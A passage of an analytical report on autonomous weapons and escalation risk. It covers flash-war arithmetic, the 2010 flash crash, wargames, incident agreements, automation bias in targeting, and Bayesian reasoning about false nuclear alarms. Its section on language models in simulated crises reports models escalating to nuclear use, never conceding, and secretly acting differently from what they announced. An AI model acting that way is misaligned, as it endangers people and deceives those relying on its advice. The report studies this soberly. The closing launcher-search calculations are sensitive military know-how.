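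No force has that many weapons, and the model leaves out ammunition. If each side has 100 weapons in the area, both values are 1.2 and A opens with a single shot, both sides run out within about 100 seconds. Losses may end the exchange sooner, because a drone that has been shot down can't fire back. Range and geography also limit how far the exchange can spread, since small drones fighting over a strait can't reach an airfield 500 kilometres away. It can spread further only if other forces are linked to it, for example by a rule that coastal missile batteries may fire whenever the patrol boats come under attack.

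A cap on responses also stops the fighting from accelerating, though it doesn't end it. If neither side may send more than five weapons in one reply, the two together fire at most ten in each round trip, or about 60 a minute.

These limits are weakest in computer networks, where distance hardly matters and an attacker can copy a program without using it up. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous military adoption of AI to be in cyberwarfare, largely for this reason, according to a summary of his interview with Rodriguez. Between drones or ships, however, a flash war would probably be a short, destructive local battle. It could not spread to all of a country's forces unless somebody had connected them in advance or a government decided to widen the war afterwards.

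Governments have usually decided not to widen a war after an accident. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, find no known case of an accidental war and write that accidents have raised tensions between countries many times without leading to escalation. But almost all the evidence comes from incidents between human crews, who could hold their fire after the first mistake. It suggests that leaders can accept the loss of an aircraft or a ship without escalating, but gives less reason to think they could do the same after losing 200 drones and a frigate in two minutes, in the middle of a crisis, with no agreed account of who began it.

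### How far the market analogy goes

In a 2018 article for Foreign Policy (CNAS, 2018), Scharre bases his argument about flash war on a comparison with stock markets. On 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds traded that day fell and rebounded similarly, some by 15%, according to the official findings reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

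The staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to an interaction between algorithms. According to their report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), a large investor had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". There were too few ordinary buyers, so high-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49% of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings (FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*).

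This churning added volume without adding buyers. Because the selling program measured only volume, the churning would have made it sell faster into a market already short of demand. Each algorithm followed its rules, and together they produced a fall that no firm had planned. An automatic mechanism on the futures exchange then broke the sequence by stopping trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

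Regulators later extended such circuit breakers to individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule under which exchanges stop trading a share for five minutes if its price has moved by 10% in the previous five minutes. Altmann and Sauer report that small crashes and interventions still happened daily in 2017, and that experts disagreed about whether the safeguards could prevent another large crash.

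On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes after it put faulty software into use and flooded the market with unintended orders. Writers on the subject sometimes mention this loss alongside the flash crash, but Knight's own system had malfunctioned and would have lost money whatever other firms' algorithms did. The military equivalent is a drone that attacks the wrong target by itself, which better testing or a limit on the drone's fire could prevent. The flash crash is more like two weapons that both pass their tests and then fight each other.

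The analogy with financial markets supports the modest claim that automated systems can interact in ways their owners did not foresee, faster than people can follow. It doesn't show how often military systems would do the same. Automated trading systems interact all day, so a rare failure has many chances to occur. Rival drone swarms would seldom meet, but their designers would therefore have few chances to learn from small failures before a large one.

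Battles have some limits that markets lack, because a missile can be fired only once, while the high-frequency traders could pass the same contracts back and forth indefinitely. Other differences make war more dangerous. Share prices recovered within minutes, but the deaths of a ship's crew can't be reversed. Traders all see the same prices, while each side in a battle relies on its own sensors and tries to deceive the other's. A trader can also switch off his program and leave if he dislikes how the market is moving, but a commander who switches off his drones during an attack may lose them.

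Markets also have an authority that can stop everyone at once. An exchange can halt trading even for firms that would rather continue, so no firm loses by stopping. Altmann and Sauer, like Scharre, stress that states have no such authority above them. The five-second pause of 2010 worked because it applied to every trader, whereas two hostile navies would have to arrange a pause themselves.

### RAND's wargame

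Some evidence about autonomous weapons comes from wargames, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented conflict. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes the best-known example, a conventional conflict in which both humans and machines made decisions. The machine speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

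The players also switched their systems to different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment. A threat to let machines respond by themselves can be frightening because it leaves a leader less room to back down. But it also exposes both sides to the machines' errors when a false detection would do the most harm. The opponent may also miss the signal, since a drone looks the same from outside whatever its setting, so a state would have to announce the change and convince the opponent that it was real.

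In the game, crewed systems also seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones, but replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Wong and colleagues concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially signals of de-escalation. Laird, who contributed to the report, gave his warning about lulls the same year.

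Wong and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, and one game can't establish how likely a flash war is. A single game could easily escalate whether such games do so 90% of the time or 20%. The result also depends on how fast the designers make the machines act and what they have them do after a false alarm. A strict cap on the machines' responses might have changed the outcome. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says that a good game raises questions about what has just happened and leads players to new insights. This game met that standard by showing that autonomy settings could be used as signals, which a drone designer might well overlook.

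Later games have not settled the matter. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to compare the tactical advantages of remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Its two experiments involved company-sized American and Russian forces, perhaps a hundred soldiers a side. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From* (League and Dawson, 2026) had AI systems play two nuclear-armed states, which tests machine advice to leaders rather than two weapons reacting to each other. Estimating *rA* × *rB* would take many repeated games with realistic response rules on both sides, and each side would need to know something about the other's rules.

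A RAND study for the US Air Force found that when deterrence fails, a single technology is rarely the main cause and more typically enables the failure. The risk was greatest when several technologies together aggravated older causes. On this view, a flash war between two states that otherwise trust their nuclear forces and talk to each other would probably remain a local disaster. The same battle would be more dangerous during a blockade, with each side's communications already failing.

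### Caps and pauses

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, warned in 2021 that unchecked global use of autonomous weapons "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation". But Klare (2023) complains in *Assessing the Dangers* that the commission's final report gave only four of its 756 pages to ways of reducing the risk.

A state could cap its own responses without waiting for a treaty. Many naval guns already react automatically, but they shoot at the incoming missile, not the ship that launched it. The model counts this response as zero because nothing lands on the other side. A navy could let machines intercept missiles freely but attack the launchers with only a fixed number of shots, after which a person would have to approve more. If B answers with 1.2 times what it receives, A can keep the exchange from growing by answering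 with less than about 0.83 times what it receives. The cap would also limit the damage from a malfunction like Knight Capital's. However, an enemy who learns the cap can attack with more than the capped force can answer. A navy that expected a surprise attack might therefore raise the cap in a crisis, when the cap would be most useful.

India and China, both nuclear-armed, already have something like a cap on escalation. They agreed to restrict the use of firearms along their disputed border, in agreements that Horowitz and Scharre date to 1996 and 2005. The agreements did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020, but soldiers on both sides generally refrained from shooting, which probably kept the number of deaths down. Unlike autonomous weapons, those soldiers understood why the rule existed, but the example still shows that rivals can limit the weapons they use even after a fight has begun.

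Horowitz and Scharre also suggest a "shoot-second" rule, under which autonomous systems fire only after someone has fired on them. If every state adopted it, no system would fire first except by mistake. In the model, the rule makes a first shot less likely but does not limit the replies. A swarm that mistook a glint for a rocket would still fire, because it would register the glint as an attack. The rule would work better if it required the system to have been hit, since a hit is harder to detect falsely than a launch. States would then have to accept losing a few drones, which is easier when nobody is aboard.

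A shared pause would copy the market's circuit breaker more directly. The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes adapting circuit breakers to military AI. Two navies might agree, for example, that all autonomous systems in a disputed area would stop attacking for ten minutes once a certain number of weapons had been fired there. Each navy would worry that the other might use the time to move into a better position. Each would also have to build software that recognised the pause and did not treat it as weakness, which is the problem Laird describes. An enemy might also fake the signal. A pause that each side programs into its own weapons avoids some of these difficulties, because it works like a cap and does not depend on a message arriving.

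### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

The most developed proposal is Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 call for states to write an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for aircraft and ships. Its model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. That agreement regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment by warships, gave crews ways to communicate what they were doing and had the two navies consult regularly.

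The central part of an agreement between states would be rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet another country's forces. States could also tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre discuss two other measures that might accompany such rules: using painted marks, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous a vehicle is, and keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas.

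This approach avoids the main obstacle to a ban on autonomous weapons, which is that nobody can inspect a rival's software. Other states can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance without knowing how it was programmed. The best rules would also be self-enforcing. Horowitz and Scharre compare them to the rule of driving on the right, since a driver who ignores it endangers himself as well as everyone else.

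Such an agreement would fill an existing gap. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. According to *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024), the fighter's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. The incident did not lead to war, but the same behaviour towards an armed drone that was free to defend itself might have led to an exchange of fire.

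Thomas Shugart's report for CNAS (2024) adds a signal that an uncrewed vehicle would send when its operators have lost control of it. This would help a government that may not know whether anyone ordered an attack on its ship, a problem that Horowitz and Scharre also worry about. The signal would work only if that government believed it, and a state that had attacked deliberately would have a reason to send it too. Shugart wants the United States and its allies to adopt such rules even if China refuses (Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*). This is sensible for response caps and safe distances, which reduce the risk even when only one side observes them. Exclusion zones are harder to adopt alone, because a state that withdraws from a disputed area may seem to be giving up its claim.

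Experience with similar agreements is mixed. Horowitz and Scharre credit the 1972 agreement with reducing the risk of escalation between the superpowers. The United States and China signed comparable agreements in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft continued. States can also abandon rules when breaking them brings a large enough advantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew before sinking it. A submarine had to surface to do so, which exposed it to attack, and the belligerents began sinking ships without warning.

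Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* argues that the time is right for an agreement, because the technology is becoming useful to armed forces but its eventual form can still be influenced. Horowitz still lists such an agreement as a proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, and suggests building on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. His modest 2026 version would mainly be a forum where states share information about the systems they deploy.

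Altmann and Sauer, who favour a complete ban on autonomous weapons, also considered a narrower agreement among the leading military powers to limit or prevent encounters between such weapons, especially swarms. They thought that states with autonomous weapons were unlikely to sign it because they would lose too much military capability. Rules for peacetime patrols would restrict states much less, and governments could plausibly accept them. These rules would apply to the first false contact in a disputed strait, but probably not to a war already under way, when both sides would have the most autonomous weapons in the field and the least reason to restrain them.

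## Machine advice and human supervision in the chain of command

If a person had to approve every attack, two forces' weapons could not start a flash war by automatically firing back at each other. Governments often offer human approval as their answer to the dangers of autonomy. But the person who approves an attack increasingly depends on a decision-support system for the evidence, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover such software. An officer who merely confirms the software's recommendation adds little to the decision, even if he is formally in charge.

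### From sensor to approval

Suppose that, in a war between two nuclear-armed states, a drone films a radar mounted on a truck. Image-recognition software labels the vehicle an air-defence radar, with a confidence score of 92%. Another program combines the sighting with intercepted signals and older reports, adds the radar to a list of possible targets, ranks it and suggests a weapon. An analyst checks the entry and passes it to a commander, who approves the strike after seeing a map, a short video clip and a recommendation.

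The analyst and the commander could each have refused. Their chance of catching a mistake depended partly on how many other targets they had to consider. An officer who receives 100 proposals in a ten-hour shift has six minutes for each. If he receives 1,000, he has 36 seconds, which is hardly enough to watch the video. More officers would help, but armed forces buy this software partly to manage with fewer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine data and identify targets. With it, 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war.

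The commander may also have little time because the target could move. If a truck is likely to drive off in ten minutes, he can't spend an hour reviewing the proposal to strike it, even if he has few others to review.

A commander may not be able to tell why image-recognition software concluded that a truck carried a radar. He can ask a human analyst for her reasons, but the software may give him only a confidence score. A score of 92% often reflects little more than how closely the image resembles the ones engineers used to train the software, and it can be badly wrong in a desert if the training images came from forests.

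Missing evidence is harder to notice than a doubtful score. Suppose the radar also detects incoming ballistic missiles, but this fact is in an intelligence file that the targeting software does not search. The label "air-defence radar" is correct, and the commander may have studied the entry carefully, but the strike would still disable part of the enemy's nuclear warning system. Entanglement makes this kind of inadvertent escalation more likely. Neither extra time nor a second analyst using the same database would help, because nothing on the screen gives the commander a reason to look further.

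Doing without the software also has a drawback. Ukraine's former deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko said that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, according to Arab News. Without it, probably nobody would have watched most of that video, and commanders would have chosen targets from a smaller and more haphazard sample.

### What is known about current practice

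Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign in the 2026 war against Iran, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process large volumes of data. According to Arab News, he claimed that the tools cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds. He also said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and when. He did not name the systems, but Kahn and colleagues, relying on a Bloomberg report, identify Maven as one of them and say it brought information to senior commanders in minutes.

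Cooper's confirmation shows that the United States used AI tools in the campaign. His speed figures describe an operation he commanded, and outsiders can't check them. Bloomberg's figure in minutes and his in seconds may refer to different steps. Even if the statement about final decisions is true of every strike, it doesn't show how long each officer looked at a proposal or what the software had left out.

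A US strike during the war hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, most of them children. The United States has not disclosed whether AI played any part, so the strike can't be used as evidence that software misled a commander. It does show how little the public can learn about a particular strike.

Reports about Israel's war in Gaza are more detailed but disputed. Israeli forces reportedly used several systems, including Gospel and Lavender, to propose targets, and analysts who had produced about 50 targets a year reportedly began producing as many as 100 a day. Early press accounts said that people checked Lavender's output only cursorily, in some cases for seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the accounts of decisions in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted.

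If so, the important human decision was the earlier choice of threshold. A commander who accepts targets with a confidence of 80% or more should expect up to a fifth of them to be wrong, even if the scores are accurate and every officer follows the procedure. A more attentive operator at the end of the chain could catch some of those errors, but he would be working against a policy that tolerates them. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that such systems leave people legally responsible for mistakes but make them feel less responsible, which may make them more willing to use force.

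### Why people accept wrong advice

In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. The Patriot's software tracks objects in the air and helps its crew tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated aid and continued because of an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

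The Patriot accidents are a standard example of automation bias, but that diagnosis depends on why the crews accepted the computer's identifications. A crew member who accepts a false identification because he trusts the computer too much shows automation bias. If his unit has taught him to accept it, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedure, and changing his attitude to computers will do little good. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction and note that their research tests only the individual's judgement.

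Automation bias leads people to follow bad advice from a machine (errors of commission) and to fail to act when the machine raises no alert (errors of omission). In an experiment that Horowitz describes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect aid for a monitoring task. These participants did worse than those without the aid. They missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when that advice contradicted their training and other evidence that was always right.

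Greater reliability can make this worse. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 5,000 correct labels has little reason to examine the next one closely. More reliable software may still cause fewer mistakes overall, but people will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

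The largest test in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

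In most rounds, participants gave an answer, then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

How often people switched after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. They estimate that the chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% as the index increased, and fell to 16% at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge of a subject makes people overconfident. People who had done well in the practice rounds also switched less.

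The curve fits the idea that beginners trust machines too much, but some of the advice was right, so switching was not always a mistake. There are also few participants at the top of the index, because only 25 in the whole sample answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9%. The trial totals include those in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also estimated the rates for wrong advice alone, adjusting for other differences such as performance in practice. They found that cadets followed it about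 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they knew about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this, but they did not test its effect. West Point selects its students, and people who apply there may differ from others in ways a survey does not measure.

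The two groups apparently rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust of AI. The number of trials in the analysis roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis may include rounds in which the advice confirmed a participant's correct answer and gave them no reason to change it.

Both experiments made the task easier than it is in a real chain of command, because participants formed their own view before they saw the recommendation. An officer working through a list of proposed targets usually sees the machine's answer first. He also has no on-screen guide for verifying it, and he may be tired or under fire. But he knows that people will die if he is wrong, which might make him more careful than a student earning a small course credit. The 8% figure is therefore evidence that trained people still accept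 some wrong advice in good conditions, but it does not measure how much they would accept in combat.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko showed five American intercontinental missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the Serpukhov-15 bunker, reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack, because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Oko had in fact registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

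Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors could still have doubted it. But thirty years later, according to Arab News, he told the BBC that if he had passed the warning on, "nobody would have said a word against it". His account illustrates how a chain of several human decisions may include only one person who questions the evidence.

Petrov was right to be sceptical even of a good sensor, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has appeared, shows how much this matters. Suppose that on any given watch the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99% of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of watches without one. The probability that an alarm means an attack is then

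P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. The result is easier to see with whole numbers. In 10 million watches there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms would be real. An officer who knows that the system catches 99% of attacks, and who takes this to mean that an alarm is 99% certain, has made a very large mistake.

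The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. The next table varies only that probability for the same sensor. Its last column assumes a second, equally good and independent sensor also raises an alarm.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% |

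These numbers are invented, but they show how events on a conventional battlefield could affect a nuclear decision. If drones have just sunk two warships and an attack seems a hundred times more likely than usual, a false alarm that an officer would rightly have dismissed in peacetime looks as likely as not to be real, even though the sensor is as reliable as before.

The last column also shows why the United States wants two kinds of sensor to agree before it accepts a warning. The second alarm helps only if its errors have different causes from the first's. If one program interprets both sensors, or if engineers trained two programs on the same simulated attacks, both readings of an event may be wrong for the same reason. If the two alarms always fail together, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 1%. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic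 Stability* that any warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated data, since there is no large record of real nuclear attacks.

Petrov's reasoning fits the same rule. Suppose that one real attack in a hundred would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms show that few. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds of an attack, given the alarm, by 50. In quiet times, the probability of an attack drops from 1% to about 1 in 5,000. Even if the chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000 before the alarm, the probability drops from 50% to 2%.

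He could reason this way because he could see how many missiles the system had counted. If software had reduced the data to the message "attack, high confidence", he could have read it faster, but he would not have seen the count, which was the most useful fact. Good software might instead factor in the count and report that the pattern looked wrong, but only if its designers had thought of that pattern beforehand.

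### Language models in simulated crises

Image classifiers and warning sensors perform narrow tasks. Large language models can also recommend actions, and several research groups have tested how they behave in simulated crises where nuclear weapons are an option.

Two studies from 2024 shaped the early discussion. Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed when the scenario did. Both studies used models that are now well out of date.

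For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. To represent accidents, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one at random intervals, and only the side whose action was replaced was told.

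The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score that the models could not see, and he measured escalation by thresholds on this scale. Nuclear signalling, such as an alert, began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of strategic nuclear attack at 850. Full strategic nuclear war scored 1,000.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached strategic nuclear threats. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower level that the accident rule raised to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

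GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A buyer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

Some features of the games encouraged boldness. They had winners and losers, the models played leaders with assigned personalities, and one scenario described a player's opportunity as one that might not come again. Losing a simulated city had no real consequences for the models, and they may have treated the exercise as the strategy game it was. Payne ran no comparable games with people, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the rules.

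A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested models in a different way and found much less nuclear use. The researchers asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios written by specialists, 76 of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising and whether extra sentences stressed the danger, and put every question to each model five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

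GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference can't come only from newer models. Part of it comes from counting games in one study and single answers in the other. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two decisions in each. If a model chose nuclear use in 2% of decisions, independently each time, at least one such choice would occur in

1 − 0.98^32 ≈ 48%

of games. A small risk in each decision becomes a large one over a long crisis. But reaching 95% would take a rate of about 9% per decision, so the remaining gap must have other causes. One is probably that each move in Payne's games responded to an opponent who was also escalating, whereas the benchmark posed isolated questions. It used a multiple-choice format and does not replicate his tournament.

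Jensen and colleagues also found that the models often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Some of this variation was deliberate, because the researchers used a setting that lets models vary their wording and choices, and they shuffled the order of the options. A stricter setting would make the answers more repeatable but not better. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

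The country the models advised also affected their answers. On average across the models, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This difference might be a bias or a reasonable reflection of different nuclear strategies, and Jensen and colleagues do not claim to know which.

These results are relevant to a staff officer who asks a language model for options during a crisis. If he asks once, the options may include a nuclear threat that would not have appeared a minute later. If he asks five times, he will see the inconsistency, but he can also pick the answer that suits him and present it as the computer's advice. Pledges of human control over nuclear use do not prevent either problem, since a person would still make the decision.

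The simulations can't show how likely a real system is to cause a war. A military system has its own instructions, documents and tools, so it may behave quite differently from the bare model. Neither study included a person who reads the advice. A general might reject a proposed nuclear strike at once, in which case the extreme answers that attract attention would do little harm. He might be less likely to notice that a model had consistently left out the option of a small concession, as every model did in Payne's games. An experiment in which officers handle a crisis with and without a model's advice would test the effect of such advice better than another tournament between models.

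### Training and the three stages of trust

Defenders of decision-support systems reply that these systems may improve human judgement. Tired, angry and badly trained people make fatal mistakes even without software. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew, under extreme stress, rejected the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian. On that account, everyone on board would have survived if the crew had trusted the system more.

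Faster analysis can also give people more time to think. If software prepares a target file in ten minutes instead of ten hours, the staff could spend another hour looking for reasons not to strike and still finish far sooner. But this depends on the tempo commanders choose, and they can use the saved time to strike more targets instead. Cooper praised the tools for allowing decisions "faster than the enemy can react", which suggests that the American campaign used at least some of the time to move faster.

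Better algorithms could also reduce false warnings. In the peacetime example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raises the chance that an alarm is real from 1% to about 9%, so ten out of eleven alarms would still be false. Crews would also see far fewer false alarms, which could leave them less practised at recognising one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz tries to reconcile the hopes and the fears by arguing that each may be right at a different time. He describes three stages. People first overrate a new technology, and automation bias is most likely at this stage. They then fall into a "trust gap" and underrate the technology even as it improves. With enough knowledge and experience, they reach calibration, when their expectations match what the technology can do.

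In nuclear warning, overtrust would lead an officer in Petrov's position to believe a false alarm. With a trust gap, officers might ignore software that had correctly identified an alarm as false. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust may be useful in detecting missile attacks. This makes sense in peacetime, when an officer who doubted every alarm from a single sensor would be right about 99 times in 100.

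Horowitz presents the stages as a simplified model and accepts that some technologies skip the early excitement. An accident can also turn an organisation against a technology altogether. His experiment with Kahn gives the idea some support, since people with middling knowledge of AI followed AI advice most. But it compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned. An army might also be at several stages at once, with enthusiastic commanders, suspicious sergeants and a few specialists who know the system's weaknesses.

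Training can speed up calibration if it makes people check the machine's work. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs encourage users to question a recommendation and verify it independently, while simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust. An armed force could require analysts to record their own identification before seeing the software's, as participants in the experiments did. It could also insert known errors into the list of proposed targets and count how many its officers catch. Both measures take time, and commanders would be tempted to drop them in a fast war.

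Experience with a program also goes out of date. Officers who have learned where one version fails may have to start again when an update changes its behaviour. In conventional targeting, they can fairly often check whether the software was right by inspecting what they hit. Early-warning crews can learn only from false alarms and exercises, because nobody has seen how their system performs in a real nuclear attack. Surprise drills can give them practice in questioning what their screens show, but a crew used to drills may mistake a real warning for another drill.

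## Autonomous search for missile launchers and submarines

An early-warning officer can safely wait to check an alarm if their country has missiles on trucks or submarines that would survive a real attack. If autonomous drones could find these missiles and guide an attack on them, waiting would become dangerous, even if nobody ever ordered such an attack.

In 2025, SIPRI said it expected autonomy to improve the sensors that locate nuclear forces and the conventional weapons that could strike them. A government that thinks its missiles have become easy to find may feel pressure to launch them in a crisis before they are destroyed. Its opponent may become more willing to use conventional weapons against nuclear targets. Even in calmer times, a government that feels exposed may build more nuclear weapons and widen the conditions under which it would use them. These effects all depend on what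 governments believe about the search, and calculations can partly test whether those beliefs are correct.

### From finding a launcher to confirming its destruction

A mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries, raises and fires a missile. To destroy one, an attacker has to find a vehicle that might be a launcher, identify it, track it until a weapon is ready, hit it, and confirm the result to know whether to strike again. Armed forces call this sequence a kill chain.

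During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 88 Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Allied pilots flew some 2,400 sorties over western Iraq, looking for launch plumes so they could destroy each launcher before it escaped. The Atlantic Council (2017) describes their success as minimal. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear-armed state would have a harder task, because it would have to find the launchers before they fired, when there is no plume to look for.

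Sensors have improved a great deal since 1991. Lieber and Press (2017) argue that better remote sensing and more accurate weapons are making nuclear arsenals increasingly vulnerable. Paul Bracken writes in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) that the United States, China and Russia all use this hunt as a model project for bringing AI into their kill chains. They want to be able to destroy the missiles and to keep up with each other in military technology. The wish to keep up could sustain the work even if the hunt had poor prospects, and the state whose missiles are the target would have trouble telling which motive was behind it.

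Autonomy could help an attacker find and destroy missile launchers. Software can examine far more images than analysts can, and a drone that steers its own search keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. If the drone also carries a warhead, it can attack what it finds without waiting for a missile to arrive. But a disarming attack can't destroy launchers one at a time, because the first explosion would warn the other crews. The drones would have to hold their fire until they had found nearly every launcher and then strike together. To coordinate this, they would have to communicate across a hostile country, which would make them vulnerable to jamming again.

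Satellites can search without entering enemy airspace, and radar satellites can do so at night and through cloud. But according to the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, one of space-based radar's three modes detects only moving objects, so it misses parked launchers. Another has a narrow field of view, so its operators must already know roughly where to look.

### How the search area grows

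Suppose a satellite sees a launcher on a road and then loses it. The launcher drives at 50 km/h, and drones arrive 20 minutes later. It could have gone up to 16.7 km in any direction, so it may be anywhere in an area of

π × (50 × 20/60)² ≈ 870 km²

Suppose also that one drone sweeps 200 km² an hour, for example by flying at 100 km/h and scanning a strip 2 km wide. In ten minutes it covers about 33 km², so covering the whole area in that time takes about 26 drones. The next table gives the number of drones needed for other delays.

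| Minutes since the last sighting | Area the launcher could have reached | Drones needed to sweep it in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55 km² | 2 |
| 10 | 220 km² | 7 |
| 20 | 870 km² | 26 |
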